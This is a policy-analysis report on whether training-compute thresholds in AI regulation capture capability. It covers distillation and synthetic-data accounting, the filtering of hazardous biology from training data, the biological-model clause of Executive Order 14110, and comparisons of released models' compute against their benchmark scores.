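Distillation is the general name for training a student on a teacher's outputs. In its strictest form the outputs are probabilities, not text. Ordinary pretraining marks the student against the one token that actually came next. In strict distillation the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "the capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 6 and Melbourne 2, and the spread over the wrong answers tells the student something that the word "Canberra" alone does not. The student's loss at that position is

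−Σ p(a) · log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's.

The teacher has to process every token that the student learns from in this way. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gives the compute as

C = 6 · N_S · D + 2 · N_T · D

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher. With a large teacher, the second term can easily exceed the first.

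*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. It found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse. Distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists and the student's training budget is modest, but ordinary training catches up when the budget is large enough.

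When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train the teacher, distillation never beat ordinary training of the same student. A developer who has no teacher and wants a single model should therefore train it directly. Distillation saves compute by reusing a teacher that somebody has already trained, so the saving that appears in an official count depends on whether the count includes the teacher's training.

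### What controlled studies have found

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A generator with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages in a polished style or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from scratch. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on generated textbook chapters alone was worse.

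The comparison flatters the rewritten text, since the web text was unfiltered. The speed-up also leaves out the generator. If a fraction s of the student's tokens is synthetic, then

generation compute / student's training compute = (2 · N_T · s · D) / (6 · N_S · D) = s · N_T / (3 · N_S)

If the generator with 7 billion parameters writes one third of the text for a student with 1 billion, generating that text takes about 0.78 times as much compute as training the student. Counting that compute cuts a saving of 5 to 10 times to roughly 3 to 6. For a student with 30 billion parameters, the ratio falls below 3 per cent, so large students keep almost all of the speed-up, if it holds at their size. Kang and colleagues have some evidence that it may not, because synthetic text helped less as they enlarged the model than as they enlarged the dataset.

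*BeyondWeb* reports a figure in the same range. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. That is a factor of 7.7, compared with 2.7 against an existing synthetic dataset of good quality. DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection of pages, so the 7.7 combines the effects of filtering and rewriting. It again excludes the compute used for rewriting.

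Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is best. Kang and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 30 per cent. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10 to 90 per cent and got the highest benchmark scores between 60 and 80. The different measures probably explain much of the gap. A student model that has seen too little ordinary prose has a higher loss on a broad collection of English text, whereas practice with questions and answers improves scores on many benchmarks. Consistent with this, Niklaus and colleagues found that their synthetic formats raised scores on factual knowledge and reading comprehension but lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense.

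The results for SYNTH, the fully synthetic dataset in *It's All Training*, depend heavily on the test. PleIAs trained three models with 600 million parameters on the same compute, and the one trained on SYNTH beat the two trained on public text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. But when Niklaus and colleagues tried an earlier release of SYNTH on their own benchmarks, it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for DCLM. SYNTH contains multiple-choice questions, and the two models trained on public text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had extra training. PleIAs gave them that training before comparing scores, so format can't explain the whole lead. Still, because SYNTH fell behind on other tests, the lead is weak evidence that it generally reduces the compute needed for training.

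### Does training on model output degrade the student?

If successive models train on the output of earlier ones, rare words and facts can disappear and the text they produce can become more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse. Some theoretical work predicts damage after a single round, even when only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic.

Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten text. Textbook-style text did raise the loss, especially in small datasets, and they interpreted this as the pattern the theory predicts. But in their own curves, a mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3 per cent of their baseline when up to 20 per cent of the data was synthetic, and that larger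 models tolerated more. The greater tolerance of larger models is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models do better with a lower share of synthetic data.

Loss of variety can also begin with the model that writes the synthetic data. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3, a family of Chinese models, write 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, followed the instructions less faithfully but wrote more varied text, and models trained on that text scored higher.

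None of this rules out slow damage over many generations of models, which Kang and colleagues didn't test. But collapse doesn't limit developers to small amounts of synthetic data, and this matters for thresholds. A developer who keeps a good share of human text can use a lot of synthetic data and still benefit.

### Why counts built for pretraining miss this compute

In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, the research organisation Epoch AI objects to how training compute is counted. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so counting pretraining captured nearly all of it. Since then, developers have moved work into stages that the usual count leaves out.

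Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher over the data and to train the student. Epoch AI writes that current policies typically count only the student's training. Its early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4 it came to about a quarter of pretraining compute, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. These policies also leave out the compute used by reward models, which score a student's answers during reinforcement learning and need training themselves, and by models that grade or filter data or build practice tasks for other models.

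Adding every item to the total wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an operation in one stage can improve a model far more than an operation in another. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Part of the improvement came from letting o1-high think longer before answering, rather than from the extra training. In a clearer example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

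Epoch AI doesn't conclude that regulators should drop compute, and its reasons are much the same as Heim and Koessler's. But it argues that periodically adjusting the threshold can't fix a measure that covers a shrinking part of what makes a model capable.

### One student, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of the tokens came from a teacher model that uses 400 billion parameters per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating them took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP.

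| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (usual US line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The student's training and the generation of its data | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.035 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The student is the same model in every row, but its compute count is nearly 40 times as high in the bottom row as in the top one. That difference is far larger than the multipliers researchers have measured for data quality.

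### Counting only the student

A developer can apply this rule using its own records, and nobody has to know who wrote the data. The rule also treats two developers alike if they download the same dataset, and it never counts an operation twice.

There is a decent argument that a threshold counting only the student's training compute misses little of importance. *SERA* notes that the teacher's ability largely limits the student's. If a law already covers the teacher, regulators have tested a model at least about as capable as the student, and the student doesn't advance the frontier. Busbridge and colleagues did see some students beat weak teachers, but that is not the case that worries regulators.

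The argument works only if the law aims to find the most capable models in the world. A regulator may also care who holds a capable model and what safeguards it has. One company might keep the teacher behind its filters while another releases the student for anyone to download and modify. Counting only the student's compute would put that release at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as a student trained without the teacher's output.

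### Adding the generation of the data

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data stops a developer from lowering its total simply by moving operations from the training run to a data pipeline. The EU counts this compute, while the Biden administration's 2023 executive order did not. A developer that runs the teacher model itself has records of that compute.

In the example, the addition hardly matters, because the teacher would have to write more than 9 of the 15 trillion tokens before the total reached 10^25 FLOP. But if only one attempt in ten passed a check, the trillion tokens the developer kept would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, bringing the total to 1.07 × 10^25. And if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on all 15 trillion tokens, the teacher's share alone would be 1.2 × 10^25. The rule therefore needs to state whether discarded attempts count,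 because including them can put a model over the threshold.

More basically, generation compute is a poor measure of what the student model gained. Replacing a 1-billion-parameter generator with a 27-billion-parameter one multiplies generation compute by 27, but in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments it did not improve the data. A developer could therefore stay under the threshold by choosing a smaller generator instead of a wastefully large one.

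Data from other people makes the rule hard to apply:

- **Bought data.** The seller may not disclose which model wrote it. Arcee AI, for example, worked with an outside firm on the partly synthetic corpus for its Trinity models, as DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes. If a supplier does such work on its own machines, the buyer's records won't show it.
- **Output from a paid service.** The developer knows how many tokens it received. It usually doesn't know the teacher's parameter count, so it can't apply the factor of 2 FLOP per parameter.
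- **Downloaded datasets.** Some makers publish the generator and the number of tokens, as Niklaus and colleagues did, which is enough for an estimate. Others don't.
- **Scraped pages.** The web now contains a great deal of text by chatbots, with no reliable mark of which model wrote it. A developer who scrapes it gets the benefit without commissioning any generation.

Double counting across developers matters less than people fear, because a compute threshold applies to one model at a time. If a hundred developers download one synthetic dataset and each counts all the compute used to generate it, the sum of their totals is far too high, but the threshold doesn't use that sum. Dividing the generation compute by a hundred would correct the sum but make each model's total a misleading guide to its capability, since a student model learns no less from a dataset because others use it too. Double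 counting does matter within a single model's total. If a developer trains a student on the same synthetic text four times, the total should include the training compute for all four passes but the generation compute only once.

### Adding the teacher's training

In theory, counting the teacher's training compute closes the gap completely. This approach fits strict distillation best, where the student's loss depends on the teacher's, which in turn depends largely on the teacher's training compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation never beats ordinary training once the teacher's compute is included, so a developer would gain nothing in the official count by distilling.

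A rule that added the teacher model's training compute to the student's would also cover many small models. PleIAs made SYNTH with small generators that had learned from a frontier model, then used it to train MONAD, a 56-million-parameter model. MONAD's own training took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. If the frontier model took 10^26 FLOP, the rule would put MONAD above 10^26, even though its own training run was less than a millionth that size. The same would apply to any small model that a university group fine-tuned on a few thousand chatbot answers.

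Deciding where the count should stop is also hard. The teacher may itself have been trained on another model's output, and developers use models even to select human-written text. The high-quality web pages in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments came from a filter that relied on the judgments of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model. A strict version of the rule would add the compute from Meta's training run to the total for every model trained on those pages.

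A law could ignore teachers that supplied less than some share of the tokens, or count only part of the teacher's training compute. Busbridge and colleagues' formula allows partial counting by multiplying each part of the teacher's compute by a factor between 0 and 1. If the teacher's compute were divided equally among ten students, the total for the student in the example would be 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold. With a hundred students, the same student's total would be 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. A minimum share of tokens avoids this problem, but a small number of well-chosen reasoning examples may matter more than a trillion tokens of tidied prose.

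A rule would probably work better if it distinguished between ways of using a teacher model. When the teacher only rewrites existing text, the student gains little that depends on the teacher being large, so counting the teacher's training compute would mostly bring in models the rule shouldn't cover. The student gains much more from strict distillation or from solutions written by a strong teacher. The rule would have to define the difference between rewriting a text and adding knowledge about its subject, but a single prompt can make a model do both.

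Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer distils or otherwise reuses an existing model. At the full factor, the student in the example would count as 2.7 × 10^25, above the EU threshold and below the usual American one. The regulator would have to know that a teacher was involved, but not its size or training compute. The correction is crude, since the same ceiling would apply to a strong teacher and a weak one. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

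## Data mix and hazardous abilities at equal compute

Filtering, rewriting and distillation can all raise the general capability a developer gets from each operation. Training data also determines which abilities a model has. Two models with the same training compute and similar scores on general tests can differ widely in the abilities that worry regulators most, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can create this difference on purpose by changing the data mix, meaning the shares of text, code and other data in the training set.

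### Removing a subject from a language model's data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how the data mix affects hazardous abilities at equal compute. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. They used an unfiltered dataset for one model and, for the others, versions without documents about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The filtered datasets were smaller, so they repeated a little of the remaining text to give every model the same number of tokens.

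The filter used technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter version dropped any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored some of them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

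The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered one. The second scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology.

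These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio, so the experiment measured a modest level of book knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures the same kind of gap in terms of compute. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When the filter removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When the filter removed only the medical tokens within documents, that fraction fell to about 1/7,000. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores outside medicine and biology stayed about the same.

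The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it presumably relies on extending the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any in the experiment. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the series would have used only roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. But even a thirtyfold gap is far larger than the multipliers of about 1.5 to 5 that researchers have measured for filtering web text by quality.

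### How easily further training restores the subject

Anyone who can download a model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

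By the formula C = 6ND, processing 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or only 0.06 per cent of the compute in the original run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in compute for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Either way, a model's total training compute would not reveal a change that matters a great deal for risk.

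More durable methods may be possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The suppression steps also use compute, so a full count of operations would rise as the model became less hazardous.

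### What filtering leaves in place

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A safeguard added after pretraining blocked this use of supplied text, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

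Compute thresholds are easier to defend when a model can look up dangerous facts with a search tool. The risk then depends partly on how well the model reads and reasons, and training compute tracks those general abilities fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find the text without the model, so the model adds little. Their reply is weaker when the model understands the material much better than the person does.

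Filtering also seems to have little effect on a model's tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up these tendencies without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can find.

Developers already filter hazardous subjects out of the training data for some of their most advanced models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in its *2025 in Review* that developers used its datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter data for several of these models. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. A regulator comparing two models by compute and public documentation would have had trouble telling which one had learned a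 hazardous subject.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Specialised biological models, by contrast, use little compute but train on data concentrated in a sensitive field. Many of them learn from sequences much as language models learn from text, by predicting a hidden part of each sequence from the rest (*AI for Biologists*, 2026). A model trained on proteins learns patterns such as which pairs of amino acids tend to mutate together because they touch when the protein folds. Scientists use these models to predict the shapes of proteins, estimate the effects of mutations and design new molecules. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could also misuse biological design tools to create pathogens or toxins.

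Training a biological AI model can be cheap. According to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein shapes, used at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 27,000 times less than the EU threshold, and training it would have cost around $10,000 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and those with compute estimates took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress in this field more than compute does. About a fifth of the models adapt existing ones, and only 3.2 per cent have any documented safeguards.

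More compute doesn't reliably make a better biological tool either. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large, general biological models on specific tasks. It adds that biological models are poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at handling cases unlike their training data. These weaknesses limit how much the models can currently help an attacker, but they also mean that the choice of training data matters a great deal.

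Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, so the largest took roughly 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. They trained some models on all the proteins in a public database and others on versions without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked the effects of mutations. As model size and training compute increased, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins.

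Further training on viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 0.4 per cent of the original compute and cost less than $80. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, even as a share of their original training, whereas in the experiments on medical text this share fell with model size. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would be harder or easier to undo in a frontier model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect. They also measured skill at prediction, which nobody can yet translate into a level of biological risk.

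### The lower line in Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 (2023) is the only US rule that made a compute threshold depend on the type of data. It required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it on "primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own.

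The clause includes no explanation for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, but a possible reason is the size of biological models at the time. The largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, about 170 times below the general threshold. A single threshold of 10^26 would have excluded every biological model, while 10^23 was near the top of their range.

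Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* initially found only one model above the lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten below it. Researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese company had built xTrimoPGLM-100B, so the order probably did not apply to it in practice. Epoch AI estimated that compute for such models was growing by a factor of 8 to 10 each year, which would soon have put many of them over the threshold. Using a larger dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) found in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* that growth had been markedly slower since 2021.

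The order never defined "primarily". The word could refer to a share of tokens, records or compute, and could cover pretraining alone or fine-tuning as well. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained on scientific text and protein databases using more than 10^23 operations. Because text made up most of its data, the lower threshold probably didn't apply.

A larger model could have avoided both reporting thresholds while training on far more biological data. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, and that a training run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens. If the average sequence had 300 amino acids and each amino acid counted as one token, these sequences would come to 2.1 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the run's data. Training on them alone would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times the biological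 threshold. But the data would still be mostly text and the run would be below 10^26 FLOP, so the developer wouldn't have had to report the model.

The phrase "sequence data" was also narrow. Tools for designing small molecules, one of the two largest groups in Epoch AI's database, often learn from chemical structures instead. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that produced candidate poisons, would probably have fallen outside the lower threshold however much compute it had used. The wording did not distinguish hazardous biology from harmless biology either. Viral proteins make up only about 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and a developer who removed them all would have faced the same threshold as one who kept them.

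The order also contained a second definition, which described the models of concern as trained on "broad data", useful in many contexts and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. Most biological models are smaller and narrower, so they fit this definition badly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats the compute figures as a placeholder that developers could check without applying the broader definition. Even so, the developer of a specialised protein model could have argued that the reporting duty was never meant to cover it.

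There was little time to settle these questions before the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

### Controlling the biological data itself

A more recent proposal would regulate access to data instead of setting a compute threshold. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Level 0, which is unrestricted, contains the vast majority of biological data. Level 1 includes the sequences and structures of proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The higher levels mostly cover data that links viruses to traits such as how they spread.

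Controls become stricter at each level. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check. The proposal concerns newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

Unlike the 10^23 threshold, this approach would work however small the model was, and nobody would have to decide whether its data was "primarily" biological. It relies on the assumption that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues point to two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. Maiwald and colleagues provide more specific evidence, having found that removing some families of viruses from a model's training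 data had little effect on its performance with others. Their support isn't fully independent, since Maiwald and another researcher worked on both papers.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the assumption could fail. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences, without the more sensitive measurements in the upper levels. If large models can generalise from unrestricted data, the levels will need to be revised. Restricting new data also doesn't remove what scientists have already published, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is public.

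### One multiplier for each ability

The single multiplier q for data quality can't describe a change in the data mix, which requires a separate multiplier for each ability:

C_k = q_k · C

Here k is an ability, such as programming or virology, and C_k is the compute a reference method would need to reach the same level of it. A pure improvement in quality would raise all the multipliers q_k by the same factor and move the model up a single scale of capability. A change in the data mix raises or lowers some multipliers and leaves others unchanged, so the model's measured capability depends on which ability the regulator tests.

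Suppose document filtering has the same effect in a 10^25 FLOP run as it had in the medical experiments. The model would perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP in most subjects, but like one trained with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the subject its developer removed. Averaging the two figures would be misleading, because the regulator may care mainly about the second.

Real datasets usually change in both ways at once. A filter that favours educational pages, for example, also increases the share of science in the mix. The gap between the multiplier for general ability and the multipliers for the hazardous abilities the law is meant to address is what matters for a threshold.

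Lowering the compute threshold can compensate for better data only if that data raises all abilities about equally. A general threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also include the 3-billion-parameter FLUX model, which scored not far above chance on MMLU.

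## How well compute still predicts capability across real models

The experiments that isolate the effect of data use models far too small to approach a legal threshold. Released models are large enough, but they differ in architecture and post-training as well as in data, so comparing them shows how much capability varies at similar compute from all causes combined. If that variation turned out to be small, data quality could hardly move many models across a threshold, and the third premise would fail.

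### How much of the variation compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected training compute and test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They modelled each score as the result of compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model:

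ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's corrected score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all the models, and 45 per cent among models from ten major developers. Between a third and a half of the variation was specific to the individual model, depending on the sample. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of each operation as those at the 10th. By the formula, that is the difference between scoring 78 and 50 per cent with the same compute. On a set of hard maths problems, the gap was 186-fold.

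The best models look more predictable from compute. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start of the period they studied, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. They attributed 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

Some of those figures look too high. The one for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With the lower number, compute still accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, so the conclusion holds. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates they had used for closed models, but that check is less reliable. Its top model is DeepSeek-V3, which they list at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design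 that sends each token through only part of the model, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Using all 671 billion in C = 6ND would produce an error of about this size. With Epoch AI's figure, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of a 1.8-point rise.

The study also left out reasoning models, which now dominate. The best public data on them is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. The effects of the two are hard to separate because developers used more compute every year while also improving their methods.

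Within a single year, most of that overlap disappears and the relationship is much weaker. Across 22 models released between January 2025 and January 2026 for which Epoch AI gives both compute and scores, the logarithm of compute accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The true relationship is probably stronger. Errors in the compute estimates weaken any correlation, several of the 22 are versions of the same model, and many of the strongest closed models are missing because nobody outside the companies knows their compute.

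### Models that did better or worse than their compute suggests

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to its compute estimates. According to its *Estimation*, the true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and about 31 of a "speculative" one. *Estimation* also says that some estimates are inferred from benchmark scores, and that analysts should leave those out when they compare scores with compute.

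| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | 90 per cent range | Index score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 | 137.7 (135.1–142.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 | 137.2 (134.7–142.6) |
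| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 to 4.1 × 10^25 | 130.6 (127.3–135.5) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^25 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^25 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

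The most reliable comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The whole range of compute estimates for Llama is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the whole range for DeepSeek-V3 is just below it. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scores eight points higher, and the ranges of the two scores don't overlap. The threshold would therefore cover only the weaker model.

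OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored much lower than expected for its compute. It used about 115 times as much compute as the same DeepSeek model, which was released a month later and scored almost exactly as well. If the errors in the two compute estimates are independent, the 90 per cent range for that ratio is about 9 to 1,500. Neither model was built to reason at length before answering, so the comparison is fairer than most.

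Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4 came out in the same month and scored within two points of each other. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute by the central estimates, but its estimate is so uncertain that the true ratio could be less than 2. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did even better for its compute, although the range of its compute estimate extends well above the EU threshold.

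Models trained with little compute aren't necessarily efficient. Llama 4 Scout used about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored 16 points lower, a gap nearly as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out eight months after Llama 4 Scout, which explains some of the 16-point difference.

### What data alone can't explain

Better data does not account for all of DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-4.5. In the controlled experiments, better web text gave multipliers of roughly 1.5 to 5, and even a multiplier of 5 would leave a factor of 23 unexplained.

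Much of the difference in capability between models trained with similar compute probably comes from post-training. The first DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 133.1. A year later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, with only about 27 per cent more compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Qwen3-235B gained six points between April and July 2025 with no change in its estimated compute. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, so these estimates may omit some of the compute used in post-training. Better data, in the form of problems with checked answers, may also have contributed, but a regulator who examined only the pretraining corpus would not see it.

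A more recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). It scored 312 points higher than K3 on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on realistic work tasks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (*K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On the usual scale for such rankings, that lead means winning about 86 per cent of direct comparisons. On Moonshot's own test of factual accuracy, the error rate fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent.

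Architecture also affects how much training compute a model needs. Moonshot found that one change to how layers pass information to each other, later used in Kimi K3, matched the standard design with 20 per cent less training compute. That is a multiplier of 1.25 with no change in data. A model's scores also depend on how much compute it uses for each answer, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from adding more tend to level off unless researchers find ways to use it.

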